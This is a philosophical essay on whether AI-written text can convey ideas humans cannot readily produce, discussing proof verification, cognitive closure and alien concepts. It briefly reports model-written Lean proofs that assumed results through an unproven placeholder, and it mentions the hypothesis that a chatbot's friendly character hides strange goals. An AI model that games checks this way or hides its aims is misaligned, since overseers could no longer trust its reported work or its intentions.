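# Can AI-Generated Text Carry Ideas Humans Cannot Readily Produce, and What Would That Do to Human Thinking?

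## What would count as an idea that humans cannot readily produce?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and writes text in reply to a prompt. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. For most of the models' short history, people used them to restate, translate or rearrange what other people had written. By 2026 the models were also producing mathematics that no person had found, including the answer to a geometry question open since 1946.

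Philosophers have long asked whether some ideas lie beyond human minds. Machine-written mathematics makes it practical to ask the more modest question of whether a program's text can give people ideas they would not readily have had. If it can, we can also ask how getting ideas this way affects their thinking. Much depends on what having an idea involves. Someone who works something out alone usually produces the idea, checks it and understands it all at once, but when machines are involved, producing, checking and understanding become separate steps.

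### Hard to find, easy to check

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes (numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves). To find them by hand, a person can try dividing 8,051 by each prime in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 22 primes, up to 79, leave a remainder, but the next one, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can confirm with one multiplication that their product is 8,051.

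The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow, and the encryption scheme RSA depends on it. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes. RSA-260, which has 260 digits, was not factored until September 2026, when an engineer named Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number that divides it. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Lu explained almost nothing about his method beyond a probable joke about paper and pencil. Anyone could still check his answer by doing the division.

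Later that month Stephen Weis factored a 270-digit number with Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced the result with little more than the number and its two factors. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips, and that the run took ten days, or about thirty years of work for one chip. A laptop can confirm the product in a fraction of a second. The keys that protect real data are longer, and *New RSA number factored* puts the effort of breaking one of the minimum recommended size at roughly ten billion times that of RSA-260.

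That estimate assumes publicly known factoring methods. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new discovery affecting encryption now in use but declined to name the algorithms, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

### Verifiers, and what Lean does

A verifier is a procedure for reliably checking whether an answer is correct. For example, we can check a number's proposed factors by multiplying them and a checkmate by applying the rules of chess, but we have no verifier for an essay on the causes of a war.

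Computers can check mathematical proofs. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b*, which equals 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. A human reader accepts this readily. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes the argument as code, and the computer accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of logic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that mathematicians trust the result because the checking program is deliberately small, so that people can audit it, and because new proofs build on a large shared library of checked ones.

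A proof that Lean accepts still needs checking. The language has a placeholder that lets an author assume a result without proving it, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 model-written proofs for using it. The placeholder is easy to screen for, but a worse problem is that Lean checks the statement as written, which may not be the statement the author intended.

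*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. The intended claim was that inside a sphere of radius *r*, the density of any packing is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, with a single constant *c* for all packings. The formal version allowed a different *c* for each packing. Both versions are well-formed statements, so a proof checker would not flag the change.

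Kallel and El Louadi think no software can permanently close this gap. Software can compare a formal statement with an informal question only after someone has put the question into formal terms, and that version may not match the original question either. They conclude that a person must eventually read the two and judge whether they match. The argument does seem to show that a judgement is needed at some point, but it is less clear that only a human could make it. The text to be checked can be short and still require an expert. The formal statements of ten results that the AI company OpenAI published in August 2026 came to about 56 kilobytes, compared with 20.6 megabytes of proof, but they contained 218 definitions written specially for these results, and someone has to compare each one with the standard meaning.

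### What checking leaves out

Understanding means grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and to use it in new cases. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) suggests that a practical sign of understanding in mathematics is being able to adapt a step of a proof when an assumption changes. Someone who understands the argument about even numbers can work out what happens with two odd numbers. If the numbers are 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, the two leftover 1s make another pair, so the sum is still even. Just watching Lean accept the original proof doesn't show someone how to do this.

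When reading was the only way to confirm a proof, people gained understanding as they checked it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out that a machine checker can confirm a proof without giving anyone that understanding. The mathematician Terence Tao expects large consequences. His *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes a website of open problems that already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have no expert to vouch for them, and several submitters admit they are not qualified to do so. Tao thinks a major result may soon have a verified proof that nobody can explain.

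OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow may already be a candidate. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), nobody is known to have read it in full. That is far from showing that humans can't follow it, and there are methods to try before concluding that they can't. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), which predicts the same problem in physics, recommends breaking a long machine argument into manageable pieces and rederiving them by familiar methods.

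People often understand ideas they could not have produced. Most people who understand Pythagoras's theorem, for example, would never have found it themselves. Schools depend on this ability, and so does the hope that people could learn from what machines find.

### How a language model writes, and how its text can carry an idea

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, a training program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, mostly written by people, one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the training program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the piece that came next in the text gets a slightly higher probability. To write, the model's software picks a next piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

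In the second stage, post-training, developers use feedback to adjust the same numbers, making the model more likely to produce replies that people rate highly or that a verifier accepts. A growing share of recent improvement comes from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific review.

None of this settles whether a model understands what it writes, but that question can stay open when we ask what its text can do for a reader. A text carries an idea if a reader can come to hold the idea by working through the text. For example, a student can learn from a copy of a proof even if the clerk who copied it could not read the language it was written in.

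A more interesting case is a proof that, unlike the clerk's, perhaps had no author who understood it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected that suitably scaled grids were about the best arrangement possible, so the number of pairs would grow only barely faster than *n*. The model's text described arrangements that beat this by a margin that grows as a power of *n*.

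Kallel and El Louadi recount that on the day of the announcement, five mathematicians posted a short version of the argument that they had digested and verified themselves, and traced its crucial ideas to earlier published work. People now had an argument that no person had written down before, whether or not the model understood it. But the five were experts, and even they had to rework the text to understand it. Most readers would get nothing from the same pages, so anyone who claims that a text carries an idea needs to specify for which readers, and with how much help.

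### Overlooked, too costly to find, ungraspable

People can fail to produce an idea for different reasons. An idea is overlooked when people could produce and understand it, but nobody is well placed to propose it. Suppose one neighbour drives an empty van to the next town every Tuesday, while another pays a courier to take parcels there the same day. Either would immediately see the point of sharing the van, but neither knows about the other's arrangement, so nobody suggests it.

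*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cognitive availability" for how likely an existing scientific community is to think of an idea, given what its members already know. The paper estimates this from publications. A combination of methods counts as available if it is close to what several authors have already worked on; one author with very wide interests is not enough. The estimate errs on the low side because researchers think of more than they publish. It also depends on the community chosen, since an idea that one field overlooks may be routine in another.

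People could find some other ideas in principle, but only with more time or broader knowledge than they have. For example, a driver with fifteen deliveries can make them in about 1.3 trillion different orders. Anyone can add up the miles of a proposed route and check whether it is shorter than the usual one, but nobody will work through all the orders by hand. Proving that no shorter route exists is harder. The factors of the RSA numbers are also in this category. The Erdős result is more difficult to classify. Its main ingredients were already in print, which makes it look like an overlooked idea, but combining them may have taken more breadth and patience than any one person had.

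An ungraspable idea is one that no human could understand, even with help. Whether such ideas exist depends on whether human minds are subject to what philosophers call cognitive closure, meaning that they cannot form the concepts some truths require. Nobody could read a proof that takes several lifetimes to get through, but length alone does not make an idea ungraspable, because someone might find a shorter proof.

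AI's successes can't show that an idea is beyond human understanding if people come to understand the idea from a machine's text. When people fail to understand such a text, the most likely explanation for some time will be that too few of them have tried.

### Four meanings of "alien"

Writers on AI often use the word "alien", but in different senses, which *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. Some mean **capability**: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls advanced AI an "alien mind" because it arises so differently from a biological one and is stronger than people in some respects and weaker in others. Some mean **goals**, as in the hypothesis that a chatbot's friendly character hides an agent with strange aims of its own. Artiles and colleagues mean **overlooked ideas** that people were unlikely to propose. People can describe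 and understand all of these in ordinary terms once they meet them.

Pierucci and colleagues consider a stronger case, **concepts people lack**. They expect a model's internal distinctions to overlap heavily with human ones, because the training text and much of the feedback come from humans, but training doesn't require the overlap to be complete. They imagine a pattern of activity inside a model that responds similarly to a promise made in bad faith, a run of chords that seems about to resolve but doesn't, a legal exception that changes a rule's meaning, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. "An expectation later overturned" roughly describes these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact for which no human word or concept exists.

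This example is hypothetical, and whether trained models contain anything like it is an open empirical question. It also concerns what happens inside a model. Whether a sentence could have alien content (a meaning that matches no concept or combination of concepts humans now have) is a separate question, because a model that draws unfamiliar distinctions internally might still produce only familiar sentences.

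### From machine text to human thinking

What machines can produce limits what people could learn from them, but how people come to accept it matters just as much. Epistemic autonomy means governing one's beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons, including reasons for trusting others. Someone who multiplies Weis's two factors has assessed the answer directly. Someone who accepts a theorem because Lean verified the proof has assessed the grounds for trust if they know why Lean is reliable and have looked at what the statement says. They keep a good deal of autonomy without understanding the proof. Someone who believes the theorem simply because a trusted chatbot asserted it is deferring to the chatbot. Understanding can suffer even when the trust is well placed. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh worries that colleagues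 who rely on these tools will lose direct experience of mathematical understanding.

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of what a group writes or thinks, and it can happen even when each member does better. Artiles and colleagues asked Claude 300 separate times for a new direction in research on language models. By a measure that discounts overlap, the answers amounted to 56.5 distinct ideas, compared with 225.2 from a method the researchers had built to search for overlooked combinations. Ten raters with postgraduate training scored a small sample one idea at a time and gave Claude's ideas the same average mark for quality as the method's. Someone who asked Claude only once would have seen a good idea but could not have noticed the repetition.

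## Are there thoughts that no human could think?

Since the 1970s, several philosophers have argued that some ideas, including some truths, are probably beyond human understanding. They reason that human minds evolved, and everything that evolved can do some things and not others. Other animals clearly lack some concepts that people have, and no amount of training gives them those concepts. It would be odd if humans were the first species without such gaps.

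Nobody can explain a truth that humans can't grasp, because doing so would show that a human could grasp it. The debate therefore relies on comparisons with animals and on a few problems that people have so far failed to solve.

### The argument from biology

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) calls it a "truism" that some things are beyond human understanding, at least for anyone who accepts that humans are part of the organic world. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also stop it growing wings. Chomsky expects that, in the same way, whatever built-in structure makes people good at learning some things will put others out of their reach.

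Chomsky calls the questions within our reach "problems" and those beyond it "mysteries", and the division is different for each species. His example is a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers. It is a mystery for rats because they can't learn it no matter how much training they get, even though it is a simple problem for us.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the same condition "epistemic boundedness" in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A mind needs some built-in structure before it can learn anything, and Fodor thought this structure must restrict which concepts it can acquire. The book is mainly about which parts of the mind are modules, meaning specialised and largely innate systems that work independently of the rest.

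Philosophers usually quote the definition of cognitive closure in McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989): a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping it. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has seen, heard or felt. It might notice that a sealed gas pushes harder on its container when heated, and wonder why. But molecules are too small to perceive, so it could never form the concept it needs to explain this, even though there is nothing mysterious about gases. McGinn thinks people are in the same position when they ask how brains produce consciousness.

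### Do limits on a mind put truths out of its reach?

Few critics deny that minds evolved or that evolved minds have limits. They disagree about what those limits imply. Tools let humans fly without growing wings, and Chomsky grants that people can sometimes match the navigation of ants by using instruments, though they lack the ants' abilities.

Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, objects that the argument confuses what a mind can do alone with what it can do with assistance, and limits on how we represent the world with limits on what we can represent. For example, a black-and-white map can show where the forests are without using green.

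Fodor's version faces a similar difficulty, because people can acquire concepts by relying on experts. Someone who has never studied physics can use the word "electron" to mean what physicists mean by it. If that counts as having the concept, built-in structure may not restrict our concepts very much. But this is a weak sense of having a concept, since a person can talk about electrons for years without being able to explain anything with them. The relevant question here is whether that person could come to understand electrons.

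So the fact that our minds have biological limits is not enough to show that some truths are closed to us. The animal cases are supposed to provide the additional support.

### A dog and the prime numbers

A dog trained to bark at two, three, five or seven lights may simply have memorised four patterns. To show that it had grasped the idea of a prime number, it would have to bark at eleven lights and keep quiet at nine, with no training on either. Almost everyone expects it to fail. Tools such as pencil and paper wouldn't help, because the dog couldn't use them. If that is right, some kinds of mind can't grasp even some fairly simple truths.

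In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a scathing review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Dennett (1991) accepts that there could be things humans will never understand. But Dennett thinks that what animals can't understand is a poor guide to what humans can't, mainly because humans have language, which Dennett considers the greatest technology for extending the brain. People can understand an unlimited number of sentences they have never heard before, and Dennett asks why these wouldn't include the sentences that best express the answers to our hardest questions.

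Chomsky's reply, made to a different opponent, is that something infinite can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences but no Greek ones, and the infinitely many whole numbers do not include the square root of two. So even if people can think infinitely many thoughts, it does not follow that they can think every thought. But this gives no reason to believe that any particular answer is beyond them.

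Dennett also points out that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons any more than it can understand the answers: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." People who wonder about consciousness are baffled, so they have at least understood the question. Dennett challenges McGinn to name a real creature that definitely understands some question but definitely can't understand its answer.

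McGinn imagines a mind that can't conceive of molecules, which would be an example if it existed. McGinn also mentions children, who often see a problem before they can follow its solution, but their limitation is temporary. I doubt the lack of a real example matters much.

 Humans are the only animals known to put such questions into words, so no other species could show us that it had understood one.

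Chomsky (2020) expects limits on the questions people can formulate, as well as on the ones they can answer. A dog isn't baffled by prime numbers, because it has no concept of them. If humans had a gap of that kind, they wouldn't be baffled by it either. So although being able to ask a question may well be some evidence that we can find the answer, understanding our own questions can't rule out such a gap.

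### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there are no thoughts that humans are unable to think. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper did before them. If they lack something that no amount of computing could supply, then Rees is claiming that part of the world is explicable only to superhumans, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in myths about gods.

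The point about speed and memory draws on the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with enough time and paper can do the same. If thinking is a step-by-step procedure, a human could work through the steps of any being's thoughts.

Several people in the discussion object that someone can work through the steps without understanding them. One person imagines computing a value of the Ackermann function in an endless notebook and being unable to make sense of the result. The function grows so fast that even small inputs give numbers far too long to write out. Another person thinks a kindergarten child could learn to manipulate the symbols of basic logic and still have no idea why anyone would do it.

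A defender of Deutsch replies that he never equates computing with explaining, and treats the ability to explain anything as a separate kind of universality. That universality would then need its own support. The comparison with myths doesn't provide it, because the prime-number maze is inexplicable to rats without being supernatural. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that Deutsch's confidence is itself at odds with science, since natural selection shaped us to reproduce.

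Fodor believed in boundedness but had some sympathy with Deutsch's worry. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, he wrote that our only real notion of explanation is explanation for us. He could not see the difference between consciousness having no explanation and its having one that only God understands. The rat example suggests that there is a difference, and we can see it in that case because we have the explanation the rats lack.

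Deutsch's best evidence is the success of science since people learned to criticise and improve their explanations. That record fits the view that humans can understand anything that can be explained. But it would look much the same if scientists had so far been working only on the part of the world that human minds are suited to understand.

Deutsch guesses that any AI that could really think would also be a universal explainer like us, so people could in principle understand any idea it had. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on Deutsch for a narrower conjecture that humans can understand whatever general methods are learned by neural networks, the type of program behind language models. They argue that attempts to explain the networks' inner workings can succeed only if this is true, which gives researchers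 a reason to hope for it but isn't evidence that it holds.

### Four-dimensional space

You need two numbers to locate a point on a sheet of paper and three to locate one in a room. A mathematician can also use four. By Pythagoras's theorem, the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √(1 + 1) = √2. The same reasoning gives √3 for a cube and √4 = 2 for the four-dimensional version. Each extra dimension doubles the number of corners, from 4 for the square to 8 for the cube and 16 for the four-dimensional shape.

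People can't picture a four-dimensional cube as they picture an ordinary one. But a student can explain why the number of corners doubles with each added dimension, and work out that a five-dimensional cube has 32. That is enough for understanding, so people can grasp an idea without being able to picture it.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, build their reply to McGinn on this sort of case. Humans would be "representationally" closed to something if they could never produce a true theory of it. They would be "psychologically" closed to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively. Their example is quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this natural, but physicists have equations that describe it accurately. People can also easily grasp a false theory, as astronomers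 did when they thought the sun circled the earth.

According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn shows at most that we would find the true theory of consciousness baffling. McGinn argues that we can observe our experiences by looking inward, but not how the brain produces them. When we look at the brain, we see things arranged in space, and we can't imagine any spatial arrangement that would remove the puzzle. He adds that we can't infer the property that explains consciousness from what we see in the brain, because explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical causes.

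The criticism works well against the appeal to what we can imagine, but the point about inference needs a different answer because it concerns which concepts scientists could ever have reason to introduce. One possible answer is that scientists aren't restricted to physical observations. They can record what people say they experience alongside what their brains are doing, and look for a theory that covers both. Dennett adds that McGinn accurately describes the intermediate concepts such a theory would need, but never checks whether cognitive science already has them. Demircioğlu argues in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* that McGinn's reasons for thinking the problem insoluble are incompatible with his claim that it has a natural solution.

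Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they haven't shown that the human mind can grasp everything. Part of the remaining dispute is over what should count as understanding. Chomsky's favourite example is gravity. For Galileo and his successors, an intelligible world was one that worked like a machine, with parts pushing on each other. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Chomsky thinks scientists never overcame this difficulty and instead gave up on making the world intelligible, settling for intelligible theories about it.

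Chomsky sees this as a limit that people ran into, while Vlerick and Boudry think people got past it. The later history supports Vlerick and Boudry. Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of a four-dimensional combination of space and time, without any action across empty space. Nobody can picture that either, but physics students learn to explain it and calculate with it.

People can reach four-dimensional space from ideas they already have by adding one more coordinate, but a dog has no comparable route to the prime numbers. We therefore can't tell from people's success with four dimensions whether there are truths that humans have no way to reach.

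### Notation, teams and lifetimes

Dennett doubts that an unaided human brain could grasp even long division. Most people who try to multiply 4,827 by 3,916 in their heads soon lose track. On paper, they only need to multiply single digits, carry and add. The notation splits a task too big to hold in mind into many small ones, and someone who knows why the method works can also understand the answer.

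A calculator lets someone who can't multiply get the right product, but it doesn't bring them any closer to understanding multiplication. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." One participant in the online discussion suggests that this worked for Einstein because the important points went back into his head, where he could reason further with them. When someone gets only the answer from a tool, they are limited by their ability to understand the answer rather than their ability to find it.

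Much the same is true of teams. Suppose a proof would take one person 90 years to read, far longer than OpenAI's 166-page proof about fluid flow would take. Thirty people could divide it up and finish in three years, each vouching for one part. They would then have good reason to believe the theorem, but none of them would know why it was true unless someone could condense the proof into a version short enough for one person to follow.

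Whether a lack of time or memory counts as closure depends partly on how closure is defined. Vlerick and Boudry exclude cases where people merely lack time, because closure is supposed to hold in principle. McGinn thinks larger brains wouldn't help with consciousness, since our concepts would still be of the wrong type. But a participant in the discussion of Deutsch argues that finite memory limits the theories that both humans and computers can entertain. In practice, a large enough shortage of memory would limit thought as much as a missing concept would.

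Whether humans can think a thought depends largely on whether it has a short explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, which means replacing many observations with something brief that accounts for them. Nobody could memorise every position of a swinging pendulum, but one equation and a starting point are enough to calculate them all. One person can find an explanation that short, and everyone else can then learn it.

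Some truths have no short proof from a given set of axioms. Using techniques developed by the logician Kurt Gödel, one can write a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "this statement has no proof from these axioms shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had a shorter proof, it would be false, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms prove only truths, the statement is true. It also has a proof from the axioms, since one could check every shorter candidate and find that none works, but that proof would be too long for anyone to finish reading.

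Yet the last few sentences explained why the statement is true. They were brief because they assumed that the axioms are trustworthy, which can't be proved from the axioms themselves. Reasoning from outside a method can therefore replace an impossibly long proof with a short one. But not every truth is guaranteed to have such a shortcut, and people who failed to find one couldn't easily tell whether it existed.

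## Can a text in a human language say something its readers have no concepts for?

Language models write in English, Chinese and other human languages, so if a model's text ever expressed something humans have no concept for, it would have to do so in words they already use. Whether this is possible depends partly on what gives words their meaning. Long before chatbots, philosophers discussed a similar question about speakers whose language nobody could translate.

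### Could we recognise an untranslatable language?

Suppose explorers meet creatures that exchange elaborate whistles, and after years of trying, nobody can translate any of them. One explorer concludes that the creatures are discussing ideas humans don't have. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that nobody could ever know this.

Davidson argued against the view that different peoples or periods organise their experience with different systems of concepts, or "conceptual schemes". He counts two groups as sharing a scheme if they can translate each other's languages, so a different scheme would need a language that we couldn't translate. But we find out that creatures are speaking by working out what they might be saying, such as which whistle goes with rain and which with a request for food. If we can't work out what any of the whistles mean, we lose our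 reason for thinking that they are a language.

Davidson thought this argument too quick because it comes close to defining a language as something we can translate. His longer argument starts from the claim that an alien conceptual scheme would have to be largely true yet untranslatable. An English speaker explains what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" true by saying that it is true if snow is white, which also translates it. Davidson thought we have no better understanding than this of truth in a foreign language, so we can't make sense of a whole language of truths that we couldn't translate.

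Most of a chatbot's text makes sense to its readers, so it is more like a language we can partly translate. Suppose a guest calls your blue sofa green. The guest may have misjudged the colour, or may draw the line between blue and green elsewhere. To decide which, you have to assume that the guest is right about most other things, and even then the evidence may not show whether you differ in concepts or in opinion. According to *Conceptual schemes* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson concluded that no one could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own.

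The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists doesn't depend on what we can conceive. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* describes the thesis Nagel rejects as the claim that if something exists, someone with mental abilities roughly like ours could conceive that it exists.

Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine. We could translate their language into part of ours, but they could never understand general relativity. If everyone were like this, a philosopher among them who argued that they could understand everything would be wrong, even if no cleverer beings existed to notice the mistake. Nagel thinks we are probably in a similar position. As the philosopher Alan Thomas puts it in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, the limits of our knowledge are no reason "to cut reality down to our size".

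Nagel's example is convincing about what exists, but much of Davidson's argument is about what we could recognise as language. We can extend the example to cover that too by supposing that the nine-year-olds found one of our physics textbooks, written in words they knew. They could follow the easy pages, and they could see that machines built from the hard pages worked. They still wouldn't learn relativity. But they would have good reason to believe that the hard pages contained something true, even if they couldn't say what it was. A mostly readable text can therefore give its readers evidence that the rest has a meaning, which the whistles can't do.

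### A cause with no name

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could produce alien content. They imagine a community where people have started dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, court rulings, social media activity and traffic data. The system identifies one crucial factor and gives some examples of it: a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody had noticed, which would only need a name. But it might fit none of our categories, and we would struggle even to say what sort of thing it was.

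We would at least know that the system was sorting cases by whether they had the factor, and we might learn to do the same from enough examples. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making program that keeps redesigning its own methods. If it started mixing distances with dates and political relations, and its symbols no longer stood for separate things, we might know even less about what its maps expressed.

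They don't think that writing in English rules this out. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a program called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. The bank explains that this means she is a poor risk, and Lucie asks what makes it mean that. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases to match the scores of human assessors. With different training data, the same program could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation instead, and nobody could tell from the digits alone which of the two a score measured. The later paper applies this to sentences. If a program prints "Lucie is high risk", it might be using our words to express meanings of its own.

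A simpler view is that the conventions of English fix what an English sentence means, whatever produces it. Cappelen and Dever accept that this is an option, even for GPT-3, the early language model they discuss. But they suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might instead depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive used in its training, extracts and stores text. They recognise that such proposals need a defence. Someone who claimed that a pet rock is saying it's snowing, because of where its quartz crystals are, would have to explain why crystals give a rock anything to say. Similarly, the web-archive proposal has to explain why the way Common Crawl handles text should affect what GPT-3 means.

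Who is right may not matter much for learning from machine text, because people interpret an English text by the conventions of English. If a model's sentences also had a private meaning, readers would miss it unless something else helped them find it.

A follower of Davidson could object that we can always translate such a system by working out what it believes and wants from how it behaves. Cappelen and Dever reply that this method might not produce a translation, since we might see that a system was sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories match its groupings. They consider their second reply more important: the method needs a speaker with beliefs and desires, or at least rational actions or knowledge, and AI systems may have none of these.

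The first answer shows that we might lack a matching word but still be able to acquire one. The second is a problem for their view, because a system with no beliefs or desires may have no contents that we could fail to grasp. They suggest something like translation may still be possible, because people build these systems to serve human desires. In the lifespan example, health officials could treat the output as information about early deaths whether or not the system believed anything.

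### Bridging and integration

If we can't translate an alien content, Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways to deal with it. The first is bridging, which means finding a content of our own that corresponds to it without being the same. A description of a painting, for example, captures only some of what the painting shows. "Ouch" expresses pain while "I am in pain" reports it, but someone who treated the two as equivalent would get by. Similarly, officials might think of the unnamed cause of early deaths as a kind of contagious stress, knowing that this wasn't quite right, and still make useful decisions.

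The second is integration, in which people acquire the new content themselves. The easiest method is to coin a word, such as "gloobish", for whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes. But people gain very little if the word only means "whatever feature the system picks out". Cappelen and Dever compare this to coining an English word that means whatever a certain line of Homer means, which would not help anyone understand the line. They want "gloobish" to name the feature itself. People often acquire such words by deferring to experts, but it is unclear whether this would work with a machine, because deferring to someone may involve respecting their knowledge, and an AI system may not have knowledge in the relevant sense.

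Workers in a packing shed might call an apple a "beeper" when a scanner beeps at it. At first, the word would mean only that the scanner beeped. After handling thousands of beepers, some workers might start to pick them out before the scanner does, and notice that they rot from the core. These workers would have learned something about apples. Others might never learn to recognize beepers, and could use the word only by listening for the beep.

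A text could help people acquire a concept by defining it in terms of familiar ones, as textbooks do with prime numbers. The result would be a combination of concepts the readers already had, so a definition can't convey alien content in the strict sense. A text could also describe many examples and leave readers to pick up the pattern, much as the workers did. That might convey something really new, but only if readers generalise from the examples in the right way.

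### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that human descriptions can't cover every distinction a model could draw. They write *M* for the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and *H* for the set that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. They call the distinctions in *M* but not in *H* "xeno-representations", and write this set as *X* = *M* \ *H*.

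The argument starts from a model's internal state, the list of numbers it has computed at a given point. A property is any set of possible states, and a state has the property if it belongs to the set. The states whose third number is above 2 form one such set, but so does an arbitrary collection of states that have nothing else in common.

Anything people write down, in words, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols. We can number all finite strings by listing the shortest first and ordering strings of equal length alphabetically. Crossing out the strings that don't describe a property leaves a numbered list of every property that has a description.

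If there are infinitely many possible states, some properties must be missing from this list. We can find one by matching each property on the list with a different state. We then define a new property that applies to the first state exactly when the first property does not, to the second state exactly when the second property does not, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list for at least one state, so it can't be on the list. The mathematician Georg Cantor used this reasoning to show that some infinite collections are larger than others. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that some possible properties of a model's states have no finite description.

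The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that a text could go beyond its readers' concepts. A text is a finite string, so if no finite string describes a property, no text by a person or a machine can describe it.

The argument also does not show that a real model uses any indescribable distinctions. A model is a finite computer file. If some pattern inside it affects what it writes, we can describe the relevant states as those in which this file gives that pattern a value above, say, 2, and attach the file. This description is finite, though useless for most purposes. Pierucci and colleagues make a related distinction between designating a representation, for example by its coordinates, and interpreting it in human concepts.

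They also point out that real models store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many possible states. Every property then has a description, if only a list of all the states that have it. The remaining gap is between short descriptions and unmanageably long ones.

This gap is enormous even for simple machines. Ten on–off switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 100 characters allows only about 10³⁰⁶ texts of up to 153 characters, so more than 99% of the properties need a longer text to describe them. With forty switches, nearly all properties need about 165 billion characters, the length of 330,000 novels of 500,000 characters each. A language model's internal state typically contains thousands of numbers.

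Most of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that no model would use. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and leave it to experiments to show which ones trained models use. But if a model used a property with no short description, that property would be hard to explain in text, because a complete explanation could be too long to read and a shorter one would leave something out.

One hypothetical example from Pierucci and colleagues is the point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (roughly, that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency). If a model represents each of these as a list of numbers, averaging the lists gives a halfway point. People have no concept for that point, but it may not correspond to any idea, just as the average of two phone numbers may not be anyone's number. They agree that the point would matter only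 if the model used it in some stable way. If it did, and researchers pushed the model towards that point, the model might start describing marriages in terms of consistency and self-reference. Readers could understand every sentence and notice the strange style without acquiring the concept behind it.

So far, researchers looking inside models have mostly found familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues think this may be because many of the methods used start with a human concept, such as truthfulness, and look for a pattern that matches it. If so, the lack of unfamiliar findings is only weak evidence that models contain no unfamiliar concepts. But this limitation in the methods is not a reason to expect xeno-representations either.

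Even if researchers found a machine concept that people lack, people might be able to learn it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that people cannot grasp, which excludes those they merely lack today.

### New words for machine concepts

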